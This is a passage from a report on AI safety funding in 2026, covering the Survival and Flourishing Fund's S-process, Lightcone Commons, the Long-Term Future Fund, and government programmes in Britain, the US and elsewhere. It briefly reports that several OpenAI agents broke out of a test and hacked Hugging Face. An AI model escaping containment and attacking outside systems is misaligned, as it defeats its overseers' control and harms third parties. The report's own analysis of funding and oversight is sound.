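6. Ben gives the testing lab its second slice (6).

The theory group ends up with $300,000, the testing lab with $200,000 and the training course with $100,000.

Averaging the two evaluators' scores would have given each applicant $200,000. The S-process gave more to the theory group because Ana was keen on it, although Ben was not. This is deliberate, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes a preference for projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that every evaluator would accept.

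Letting one enthusiastic evaluator secure a grant suits a field where good ideas have often looked strange. But the most enthusiastic of a dozen evaluators may be the one who has misjudged the project. Funders can limit the damage by drawing curves for the evaluators too, so that those they trust less direct less money.

The process also rewards some dishonesty. Suppose Ben pretends that the training course is worthless. He then spends his second slice on the testing lab, Ana pays for the course, and Ben gives the lab a third slice. The result is worth 31 points by his true values, instead of 29. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who has been an evaluator four times, concedes that people can game the process somewhat but thinks everyone would notice. His defence relies on evaluators knowing each other's real opinions, which is easier in a small group.

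### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund split its main 2026 round into a Main Track and two specialised tracks, for freedom and fairness. It told applicants that the Main Track would have the largest budget (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). The table compares the fund's estimates with the recommendations as of mid-October.

| Track | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main | $10–20 million | $13.5 million |
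| Freedom | $2–4 million | $31.2 million |
| Fairness | $2–4 million | $8.0 million |
| "Synthetic Mean Recommender", apparently an average of the human evaluators | None | $10.4 million |
| **Total** | **$14–28 million** | **$63.1 million** |

The total rose largely because of Moskovitz's $29 million. The reversal between tracks shows how little applicants could have predicted. Funders set each evaluator's budget only at the end, so even the evaluators know little beforehand about what anyone will get.

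One evaluator published a blunt account of the round, *SFF is very suboptimal*, before the funders made their decisions. The organisers had asked for 30 hours of work, which was not nearly enough. One task was to skim 150 to 200 applications in an hour, at around 20 seconds each, and score them for interest. The evaluator read no application in full, and others often worked from AI summaries.

The curves also caused trouble when one experienced evaluator drew them so that money stopped being useful to any applicant after the first $1.7 million. After a colleague objected, the evaluator raised the limit for some applicants. Otherwise, the program would have treated a large laboratory and a one-person project as having the same maximum useful budget. An evaluator, possibly the same one, replied that the figure made more sense in context.

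The company that runs the process disputed several details. It said that it had required evaluators to form opinions on only 50 proposals and that the software let them divide up the rest. But it confirmed that the number of proposals had risen from about 120 in 2025 to about 200. Zvi, who sometimes spent several times the allotted 30 hours, found the specific criticisms valid but still viewed the fund positively overall.

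Twelve evaluators working 30 hours each would have put in 360 hours, or one hour for every $175,000 recommended. Even if they had all worked three times as long, they would have recommended nearly $60,000 per hour of work.

In September the company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators", and that the company had declined to handle some grants that evaluators wanted. The company had also asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, and later had to correct the impression that they held a veto. In October the fund withdrew a recommendation it had already announced, because it objected to the recipient's public statements.

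Applicants waited five months from the deadline to the announcement. For those who cannot wait that long, about 40 individuals each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for faster "speculation grants". They approved over $8 million in April and May. This adds regranting to a panel, and it probably kept some projects from running out of money by September.

*SFF is very suboptimal* guesses that the round's grants would achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, but nobody has measured this share. If it were 60%, better selection could add as much value as increasing the budget by two-thirds.

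### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, helped to build the S-process software. In July 2026 it launched its own version, Lightcone Commons, which tries to fix many of these faults. Applicants fill in four sections and can edit them after submitting, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. Evaluators can ignore subjects they know nothing about and recommend people who never applied.

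Funders who like the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. The launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, gives the example of one funder willing to take a project up to $100,000 and another willing to take it to $150,000. If their budgets are $10 million and $5 million, the first pays $66,667 of the shared $100,000 and the second pays $33,333, plus the last $50,000 alone. This addresses a familiar problem in charity, where every donor would rather give last, after others have paid for the projects that everyone likes. Funders may still be tempted to hide their enthusiasm, as Ben did.

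The platform adds 5% to the cost of each grant, 3% for itself and 2% for the evaluator. On $45 million, the evaluators' fees would be $900,000, or $60,000 each if all fifteen shared them equally. Paying evaluators should buy more of their time than the Survival and Flourishing Fund got. But their pay rises with the amount of money they direct, so they earn nothing for advising a funder to keep its money.

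Funders cannot block each other's grants. The platform's founder, Oliver Habryka, wants people who disagree strongly to be able to use it together. The drawback is that a project most funders consider harmful needs only one supporter to get funded. The older fund at least asks outsiders about disputed grants.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Applications closed in late August, and by November the platform expected to make about $45 million in grants. The round has since ended, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*. The prediction market company Manifold Markets received one of the grants, for $275,000. The target of two months from deadline to decision is a large improvement on five months, and Habryka wants to move to monthly rounds.

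The launch also drew money from several sources. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it. But he and Moskovitz are the main named funders of both systems, and some evaluators have worked on both, so an applicant rejected by one does not get a fully independent second opinion from the other.

### Small grants and the end of the Long-Term Future Fund

Some projects are too small or too urgent for a lengthy evaluation. Manifund's regrantors and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund can decide quickly because one person often makes the choice. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, which takes an applicant's view, praises the Tactical Opportunities Fund for its speed but notes that it concentrates on emergency funding rather than continuing support. BlueDot Impact, known mainly for its courses, started making grants in 2026. In September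 it took over Coefficient's programme for funding career changes and training.

For years many individuals had gone to the Long-Term Future Fund instead. Its managers worked part-time and chose grants by voting independently, then talking until they agreed. In the early 2019 round, they reopened applications for two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived past the deadline. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended $923,150 in grants that round and published its reasoning. By the end of 2021 it was making more grants and had less time for each, so its explanations became shorter, as the fund acknowledged in its *December 2021* (2021) report.

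The Long-Term Future Fund was particularly strong at funding early-stage researchers outside universities. Its *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* argues that the fund was the most obvious place to apply for much technical safety work, and sometimes the only one.

After FTX collapsed, the Long-Term Future Fund had to become stricter. By the fund's own scores, its new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. The fund was spending about $1 million a month in spring 2023, and by July it had reserves of $993,000, roughly one month's grants (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023). Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of the fund's 2022 money. To help the fund become more independent, Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 that small donors gave, up to $3.5 million.

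After the rescue, giving fell to $1.2 million in 2025, about a tenth of the 2023 pace, and in August 2026 the fund announced it was closing. It set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts applications.

Other small programmes turn away most applicants. In 2025 the blog Astral Codex Ten received 654 applications across many causes and funded 42. Its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) explains that the blog rejected some good ideas because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth. A researcher with an unusual plan and no institution may therefore still struggle to get funding, even though AI safety funders have more money than ever.

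### What past grants achieved

Independent checks on results are rare. In 2021 the forecaster Nuño Sempere checked the outcomes of 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2018 and 2019. Roughly half had gone as well as hoped or better, a quarter had disappointed, and he found too little information to judge the rest. He worked mostly from public sources, so the last group could include both successes and failures that were never publicized.

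Sempere's review is based on actual results, such as papers and projects. But the ratings were one person's opinion, and they measure success against expectations. A grant that slightly exceeded low expectations could therefore be rated more successful than a gamble that came close to an important discovery. He also could not tell what the recipients would have done without the money.

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety built models of training programmes, including its own, to estimate how many extra years of research each would produce, adjusted for quality. The models used known figures, such as cost and number of participants, but depended heavily on guesses about participants' future careers.

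A simplified version shows how much those guesses matter. The summer programme for students that the FTX Future Fund supported cost up to $490,000 for as many as 100 students. Suppose it cost the full amount and 10 of the students become safety researchers. If the programme caused one in five of those careers, it produced two extra researchers at $245,000 each. If it caused one in fifty, each extra researcher cost $2.45 million, though the attendance list would be the same in both cases.

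Some figures exist on what participants in training programmes do afterwards. ML4Good runs short, intensive courses in machine learning and AI safety. Charbel-Raphaël, one of its co-founders, writes that participants estimate about half of their current work in the area would not be happening without it. People who have just enjoyed a course (98% would recommend it) may overrate its effect on them and underrate the other routes they would have found.

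Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant of $250,000 to what became MATS, a programme that pairs trainees with experienced researchers, is probably the best-known success. The first group had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This observed outcome is impressive, but MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, and the people it accepts might well have found such jobs anyway. If half of the alumni in these jobs would have got them without MATS, the programme still changed the careers of about 40% of its alumni, without counting anyone who became a better researcher.

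Astral Codex Ten may have the best practice for other funders to copy. It followed up with its first grant recipients after one year and again after three. Its first two rounds cost about $3 million in total, according to the follow-up quoted in *Mo Putera's Quick takes* (Putera, 2023). Few of those grants concerned AI, and recipients reported their own progress, but checking on a fixed date makes it harder for a funder to remember only the successes.

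In a 2025 essay calling for more AI safety funders, Coefficient claimed that outside donors could find grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant, the last one it considers worth making. There are good reasons to expect some advantage, since Good Ventures avoids certain subjects and many organisations want a second source of money. But the range is a judgement by Coefficient's staff, who were trying to recruit donors, and isn't based on a comparison of what the two kinds of grant achieved.

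A donor would also need to know whether Good Ventures would have paid anyway. If so, the gift merely frees Good Ventures to make one more marginal grant, and the multiplier is 1. Let m be the claimed multiplier and r the chance that Good Ventures would have funded the same project. The expected multiplier is then:

(1 − r) × m + r

If r is 50%, the claimed range of 2–5 falls to 1.5–3. That is still worthwhile, and donors can raise it by choosing projects that Good Ventures has ruled out.

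The old multiplier may also now be too high or too low, because both sides of Coefficient's comparison have changed. Listed philanthropic giving was on course to more than triple between 2025 and 2026. Open Philanthropy's rule of thumb is that doubling total funding halves the value of an extra dollar, which implies that a dollar in 2026 would do about 31% as much good as one in 2025. It would do more good than that if the supply of good projects also grew, as it surely did to some extent.

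### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

Money was clearly the constraint in 2023. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* passed on advice that applicants ask for less, because a smaller request might stand a better chance. That year Lightspeed Grants, a fast programme that Habryka's team ran, received about 600 requests. One of its evaluators thought $15 million to $20 million worth of them deserved funding, but the programme recommended $9.62 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

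By 2026 Coefficient considered staff time the main limit on its work. While recruiting that spring, it predicted that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Hiring one fewer would usually leave that money unspent for another year.

An occasional evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund could immediately name five established organisations that might each make good use of another $10 million. He was puzzled about why Coefficient needed more full-time staff if part-time evaluators could find such grants in a month or two.

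Coefficient gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It might be looking for other donors to reduce its dependence on Coefficient. It might have worthwhile uses for the money that fall below Coefficient's standard. It might have grown since its last grant, and nobody has had time to reassess it. Or its application might be waiting in the queue. More grantmakers would help with the last two, and more donors would help with the first. In the second case, Coefficient has decided not to fund the work.

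The bulletin's staff numbers allow a comparison between funders. They are estimates, in full-time equivalents, and include some people who do not choose grants.

| Funder | Staff | Expected for 2026 | Per member of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 3 | $250 million | $83 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 1 | $40 million | $40 million |
| Coefficient Giving | 75 | $1 billion | $13 million |
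| BlueDot Impact | 1 | $11 million | $11 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 10, plus part-time evaluators | $64 million | $6 million |
| Manifund | 2, plus regrantors | $8 million | $4 million |

The OpenAI Foundation's figure shows what a real staff shortage might look like, since three people had not published a list of grants by November. The variation among other funders suggests that there is no fixed amount of money one person can handle. A funder can always give out more money by scrutinising grants less. Careful judgement is the bottleneck, but how much a grant needs is a guess, because nobody has compared the results of quick and slow decisions.

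Coefficient's own experience supports this. It has hired aggressively, but it also attributes its faster pace to shorter investigations and fewer approvals, so its rules were part of the bottleneck.

There may also be too few good projects. Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of staff had held back its technical grants. But when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to fund. Coefficient now spends more time creating such projects. Its Project Tailwind scheme offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million, depending on their progress.

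*What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) proposes that specialists work out what the field needs, design projects to meet those needs and publish the plans. Applicants currently do this themselves, and must also persuade a funder that they are the right people to run the project. Under the proposal, grantmakers would judge only whether a particular team can carry out a plan. This would save time on each application, but it would also give the people who write the plans a great deal of influence over the research. The approach probably suits a new testing service better than an original theory.

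The shortage of staff is not permanent either. Much of the new money depends on the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked what would happen if the leading companies lost around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted passed on an AI model's estimate of a 10% chance, but would have guessed higher. After such a crash, the field could have many experienced grantmakers and little money to give away, as in 2023.

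### Does funding discourage ambitious research?

Braun (May 2026) complained in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that jobs and funding in AI safety were biased against ambition. He wanted to thank researchers who had taken on fundamental problems, whether or not they had succeeded. His examples included the mathematical theory of agents, the theory of deep learning and some interpretability work.

A grantmaker can check after six months whether the team on a modest project has built the test it promised. A plan to explain why neural networks learn what they do may produce nothing comparable for years, and its author may have no conventional credentials. Braun later accepted that this makes such proposals very hard to judge in any field, and that Coefficient was actively trying to overcome the problem. He also said that his examples had all received some funding. Much of his complaint was about pay.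 He expected that one independent researcher he admired could earn at least ten times as much at an AI company for less ambitious work.

A commenter named Buck doubted that ambition deserved so much credit. He was glad that one theoretical research centre existed, but thought work on the inner mechanisms of models had probably been bad for the field overall, because talented people could have done something more useful. He also thought an air of ambition had made that research worse, with people overstating their progress. If he is right, a funder that demands early results sometimes keeps researchers from wasting years. The two men mainly disagree about how much each kind of work is worth, which can't be determined from grant records.

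The records suggest that funders are willing to support some ambitious work. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP research areas* (2025) invited proposals on about twenty topics, including theoretical work and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". Most of the others were experiments on existing models. Resolution and Tsimerman's institute have since received a total of $170 million. One grantmaker's 2026 plan, *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, seeks technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to systems far more capable than people.

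The largest of these bets went to people with strong reputations. Unknown researchers with equally ambitious ideas have a harder time getting funded, and they lost an important source of support when the Long-Term Future Fund closed. The S-process may help them a little, since one enthusiastic evaluator is enough for a project to be funded.

Prizes for finished work may help more, because the funder does not have to predict success. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people. In 2026 it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants and separately awarded $75,000 in prizes for existing work. A prize comes too late to cover a researcher's living costs during the work, but the winner can show the next funder a result.

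## Case reports: government programmes and scientific bodies

Public money takes longer than a donor's to reach researchers because a minister or legislature has to approve a budget, an agency has to write a call for proposals, and reviewers have to rank them. There are few public programmes for AI safety, so it is possible to look at each one and ask what started it, whether that was a persuaded minister, a summit, an official inside an agency, a donor's offer to share the cost, or a frightening incident.

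### How Britain's taskforce became an institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, mentions safe AI but gives the taskforce the job of "accelerating the UK's capability" in the technology.

The emphasis soon changed. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised them by asking why they had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. All three agreed to let the taskforce test their models before release.

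In June the government appointed as the taskforce's chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had called in the Financial Times for a slower race to "God-like" AI. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, it also told the taskforce to lead research on AI safety. Hogarth then wrote "We have £100m to spend on AI safety" in a message advertising for staff, which *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest* shared on an effective altruism forum. Two months earlier, ministers had described the same money mostly as an investment in British industry.

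Sunak made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of an international summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, he promised to keep investing for the rest of the decade. The table lists the main events alongside the funding.

| Date | Event | New public money |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Government announces the taskforce | £100 million |
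| May 2023 | Sunak meets the three chief executives | None |
| June 2023 | Hogarth becomes chair | None |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit; the taskforce becomes an institute | A promise, with no sum |
| February 2025 | Labour government renames it the AI Security Institute | None |
| June 2025 | Spending review | £240 million for the four years from April 2026 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents escape a test and hack another company | None |
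| October 2026 | Budget | £120 million |

Open Philanthropy had funded the group behind the declaration, so philanthropy probably influenced what Sunak asked in May. But he had already announced the £100 million, so neither philanthropy nor the summit can have produced it. Sunak, Hogarth and the summit redirected an existing budget towards safety and made the body that spent it permanent.

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports the largest sum, £240 million, as part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI plan. DSIT (2025), the department responsible for science and technology, gives the annual figures as £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". That was a small cut, and inflation would have made it larger in real terms. Still, Labour had kept a Conservative prime minister's project going for longer than the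 Future Fund existed. The institute already had staff and a line in the budget, so ending it would have required a decision to close it, which nobody made.

At October 2026 exchange rates, £66 million is about $88 million, which in 2025 would have placed the institute second to Coefficient Giving among the listed philanthropic funders of AI safety. But much of the budget pays for the institute's own testing, so the comparison overstates how much it gives in grants. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has roughly 100 employees and that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested.

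The institute's funding gave it little power over the companies. Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and the companies refused. The government dropped the request, and TIME reports that officials thought it was more important to stay on good terms with the companies because the institute depended on them for access. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, but it often did not disclose its results or whether a company had acted on them.

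### An incident and a larger budget

Of the British funding increases, the one in October 2026 is the most likely to have been caused by a public incident. In July several OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Seven weeks later HM Treasury announced the extra £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute spends all of it by March 2030, its four-year budget will rise by half.

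Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the money with the security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Treasury gave another reason, that the economy will only benefit from AI if public services and businesses can withstand attacks. The other items in the package fit that reason well:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
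- £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for cyber defence

The institute received 29% of a £415 million security package. Most of the rest will fund the use of AI to protect people from attacks and disease, which mostly isn't research on making AI systems safe. Crediting the incidents with £415 million for AI safety would overstate their effect more than threefold.

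By November the institute was adding to the pressure. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, read to a parliamentary committee from a letter in which the institute warned that AI's abilities could outpace human control. The institute also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham found it "unbelievable" how fast the issue had grown since he took office. The letter became public five weeks after the £120 million, so it is better evidence about the next budget than the last one. The institute has an interest in its subject being seen as important, but its staff have tested the systems, which few other people in government could do.

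### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay outside researchers. Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under‑resourced challenges of our time" in Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The project began with over £15 million. It offered grants of up to £1 million, venture capital for companies with commercial ideas, and £5 million in credits for Amazon's cloud computing services.

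More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, selection went in three steps:

1. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice and the quality of the team. They shortlisted 101.
2. Shortlisted applicants worked with the institute on their plans and budgets, and on their account of how the research would reduce risk.
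3. Expert reviewers read the full proposals, and a moderation board compared them. Sixty succeeded.

About 7.5% of applicants won grants, as did 59% of those shortlisted. The institute announced the grants in February 2026, nearly seven months after the launch. That is longer than the five months that frustrated applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but the fund's figure starts at the deadline, while the institute's includes the time the call was open. Applicants to the institute also got more support, since promising teams received help with their plans before the final decision.

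The range of winners is probably the best argument for the project. They include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and information shape behaviour, and researchers at Stanford who want to make the outcome of training more predictable. Critics of effective altruism complain that AI safety researchers mostly hear from one another, and a public call from a government seems to reach people a private funder wouldn't find through its contacts. However, the number of institutions doesn't show how many applicants were new to the subject.

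The fund had grown to £27 million by the time of the awards. Its backers fall into four groups:

| Group | Backers |
|---|---|
| Public bodies | The British institute and its Canadian and Australian counterparts, UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services |
| Philanthropy and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy and Sympatico Ventures |
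| Scientific body | CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation |

OpenAI's £5.6 million is 21% of the £27 million total and nearly half of the £12 million the project added after its launch. The public share is therefore below 79%, because other companies and donors also contributed. The average grant was £450,000 if the whole fund went to the 60 projects. If the total includes Amazon's credits, the average cash grant was nearer £370,000.

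Public funding appears to have attracted the new company money, though the AI Impact Summit in India may also have helped. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* records that the companies made their pledges at the summit, where a company has an obvious reason to want good news to announce. OpenAI might otherwise have spent the £5.6 million on safety research of its own choosing, but the money went to a process that OpenAI does not run.

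Some of the people involved had more than one role. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the OpenAI board member Zico Kolter among the project's advisers. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, won a grant, and OpenAI became a funder. Advising a programme is different from scoring its applications, and these overlaps don't show that anyone acted improperly. But governments draw on the same small circle of experts as private donors, so public money doesn't remove conflicts of interest.

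Irving, formerly a chief scientist in government, now leads Resolution, which has a grant from Coefficient Giving more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's fund. His move shows that a government can train people and make a subject more respected, but still lose senior scientists to work funded by a donor with more money.

### Safeguarded AI: a bet on one idea

The British government set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to fund risky research. ARIA hires programme directors, who each design a programme around an idea of their own. One of them, the mathematician David Dalrymple, had sketched a plan for provably safe AI before he joined. ARIA backed it with £59 million as the Safeguarded AI programme.

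Under the plan, scientists write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as a power grid, and a specification of the outcomes they will accept, for instance that the probability of a blackout stays below a certain level. Before an AI system may act, it has to supply a proof that its proposed action meets the specification according to the model. A simple program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it.

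The approach's weak point is its model. A proof about a power grid is of little use if the model leaves out a kind of storm that can bring down the lines, and nobody knows how to adequately model a conversation or a political campaign. The approach therefore suits engineering better than general-purpose assistants.

This is the clearest case of an insider bringing money to AI safety, because ARIA gave one person the authority and the budget. DSIT plans to raise ARIA's total budget from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. The plans do not reserve any of it for AI safety, so ARIA's future funding for AI safety depends on whom it hires.

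Dependence on individuals becomes a problem when they have other interests. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair and a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to remain chair. In her letter, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how ARIA would protect commercially valuable information. Sunak also became an adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had made decisions in expectation of the job.

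### The American programme that a donor helped to pay for

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the computer science research at American universities, invited proposals for research on safe machine learning. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million of the $20 million.

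Under the terms, the NSF ran the peer review, usually with three to ten outside experts per proposal, and chose the winners. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read unsigned reviews, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. The two organisations had more influence over the subject of the research than over the selection, because the call described a shared goal. Applicants had to define safety precisely and show how they would test for it. The rules excluded work that made systems safer only by making them more accurate.

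The first 11 projects received $10.9 million. According to the NSF's published descriptions, most concern robots, vehicles, power systems or general theory. Only two, one at Harvard and one at a UCLA-led partnership, are mainly about systems that generate text or other content. That is a reasonable portfolio for a science agency, and methods from robotics may prove useful elsewhere, but a donor worried about very capable language models would have chosen different projects.

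Whether Open Philanthropy's $5 million did more good than direct giving depends partly on what the NSF would have done without it. Let q again be the value of a programme dollar relative to a dollar of direct giving. If the grant brought the whole $20 million programme into being, it did more good than direct giving if 20 × q was greater than 5, so q had to be above 25%. If the NSF would have spent its own $15 million on similar work anyway, the grant added only $5 million, and q had to be above 100%. The records do not show which assumption is closer to the truth. Neither calculation includes the indirect benefit that an NSF grant makes a subject respectable for a young professor to work on.

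The programme's last deadline was in January 2024 and the NSF has since archived the call, so the later cuts to American science did not end it, but they made it a poor model to rely on. In 2025 the NSF cancelled well over a thousand existing grants across many fields, and its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, who had announced the safety awards, resigned. The White House asked Congress to cut the agency's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for 2026, but Congress approved about $8.75 billion.

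The budget request suggested a collapse in funding. Congress refused most of the cut, but the final budget doesn't show the grants that were cancelled. Researchers had to plan around both the proposed cut and the cancellations, and a university deciding whether to hire in 2025 couldn't know what Congress would do.

### AI Forge and the language of national security

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the NSF announced the next American programme, AI Forge, in June 2026, working with a centre at the standards agency NIST. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and, according to GovSignals, now has "Super Intelligence" in its name.

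DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the programme with an economic argument, that important military problems remain underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use. The first roadmap set out 15 challenges in interpretability, control and resistance to deliberate attack. The 2023 programme had expressly excluded research on securing systems against attackers.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for a DARPA programme on exactly these three subjects, with the same two partners. None of the cases comes closer to a documented cause. DARPA (2026) also credits conversations with the plan's writers and a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The documents do not show who persuaded the plan's writers.

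The government dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name but still paid for some of the same work under another heading, so the change of language may matter less to safety researchers than it seems. The second round of AI Forge covers how to control AI systems that carry out research by themselves, and how to check scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI have long wanted answers to both questions.

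EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* reports that awards are expected to range from $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to one year, whereas the 2023 grants could last four years. Universities are slow to hire, so a one-year award will favour teams that already exist. DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, which keeps them current but makes them a weak basis for doctoral research.

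The companies' participation in the workshop has similar benefits and drawbacks. They know where their systems fail, and AI Forge intends to give universities access to the companies' models and computing power. But the companies also helped decide which failures the public should pay to study.

### Canada, the European Union, Singapore and China

In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years (roughly US$7 million a year) for an AI safety institute, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion package for AI. CIFAR, a scientific body, runs much of the research with this government money. Some Canadian money also goes abroad, since both the institute and CIFAR support the British Alignment Project.

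The main cause of government funding in the European Union has been the AI Act, which obliges the Commission to supervise the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office therefore needs people who can test them. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of contracts for technical help with risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. Contracts of this kind pay for tests that a regulator needs now and give researchers little freedom to pursue their own ideas.

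As in Britain, Singapore's budget existed before the safety mission did. In 2022 it put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, at first for subjects such as privacy, and in 2024 it named the centre its AI safety institute. Advocates may find it easier to repurpose an existing centre than to win a new one, although the old purpose then loses money. Private donors are also active in Singapore. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the Singapore AI Safety Hub among the grantees of the Astralis Foundation.

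China presented an AI Safety and Development Association to other governments in February 2025. It is a network of existing universities and institutes and launched without an announced budget, so its members get their research money from ordinary science funding. Comparing the budgets of national institutes would therefore show no Chinese spending on AI safety, although there is surely some.

### Why the cases cannot settle the cause

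Five events between November 2022 and November 2023 might explain why Britain created a safety institute: the release of ChatGPT, the declaration on extinction, the meeting in Downing Street, Hogarth's appointment and the summit. Their dates can rule out some explanations, but can't establish whether any one of these events was enough or all five were needed.

Attending the Bletchley summit was evidently not enough to lead a government to fund AI safety on Britain's scale. Many governments attended, but the British institute had around ten times the budget of the American one that started at the same time. Germany's official response was that it was "interestedly taking notice", and it founded no institute of its own in the following year. Britain's prime minister had taken up the subject personally, but Britain was also the host and already had £100 million available, so comparing countries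 gives only limited evidence of why it spent more.

Failed campaigns are harder to see than successful ones. If advocates privately pressed 20 governments for a research programme and two agreed, the success rate would be 10%, but a collection of case reports would contain only the two successes. Anyone deciding whether to pay for a campaign needs to know the success rate, which is p in the earlier formula, and can't work it out from the case reports.

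Official explanations also call for some caution. Ministers use press releases to show that they are in charge, so they tend to attribute decisions to foresight rather than panic, while advocates tend to credit their own recent lobbying. Internal papers would be better evidence. If the Treasury was already considering more money for the institute before July 2026, the incident at Hugging Face did not start the process, though it could still have increased the sum.

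In several cases, governments have paid more readily when safety served a goal they already had, such as industrial leadership in Britain in 2023, national security in the United States in 2026, or enforcing a law in Europe.

### Raising money by requirement

A government can also increase spending on safety by requiring companies to pay for it. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six AI companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that the auditors must be in place by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

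Nobody has published a price for these audits. If each cost $5 million a year, the six companies would spend $30 million a year, nearly as much as the entire Alignment Project. A broader requirement could raise far more. For example, 0.1% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested in the first three quarters of 2026 is about $500 million, close to the total the listed philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025.

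Requirements also don't compete with services such as hospitals for government money. They create steady customers for testing organisations that now depend on grants, which would free donors' money for research that no company will buy.

But an audit requirement funds audits, such as checks on whether a company follows its own rules or whether a model can help to design a weapon. It will not fund a theory of why models deceive unless auditors find they need one to do their work. Auditing may even draw skilled evaluators away from research by offering better pay. Companies that choose their own auditors will also be tempted to pick lenient ones, so the rigour of audits depends heavily on who approves the auditor and who sees the report.

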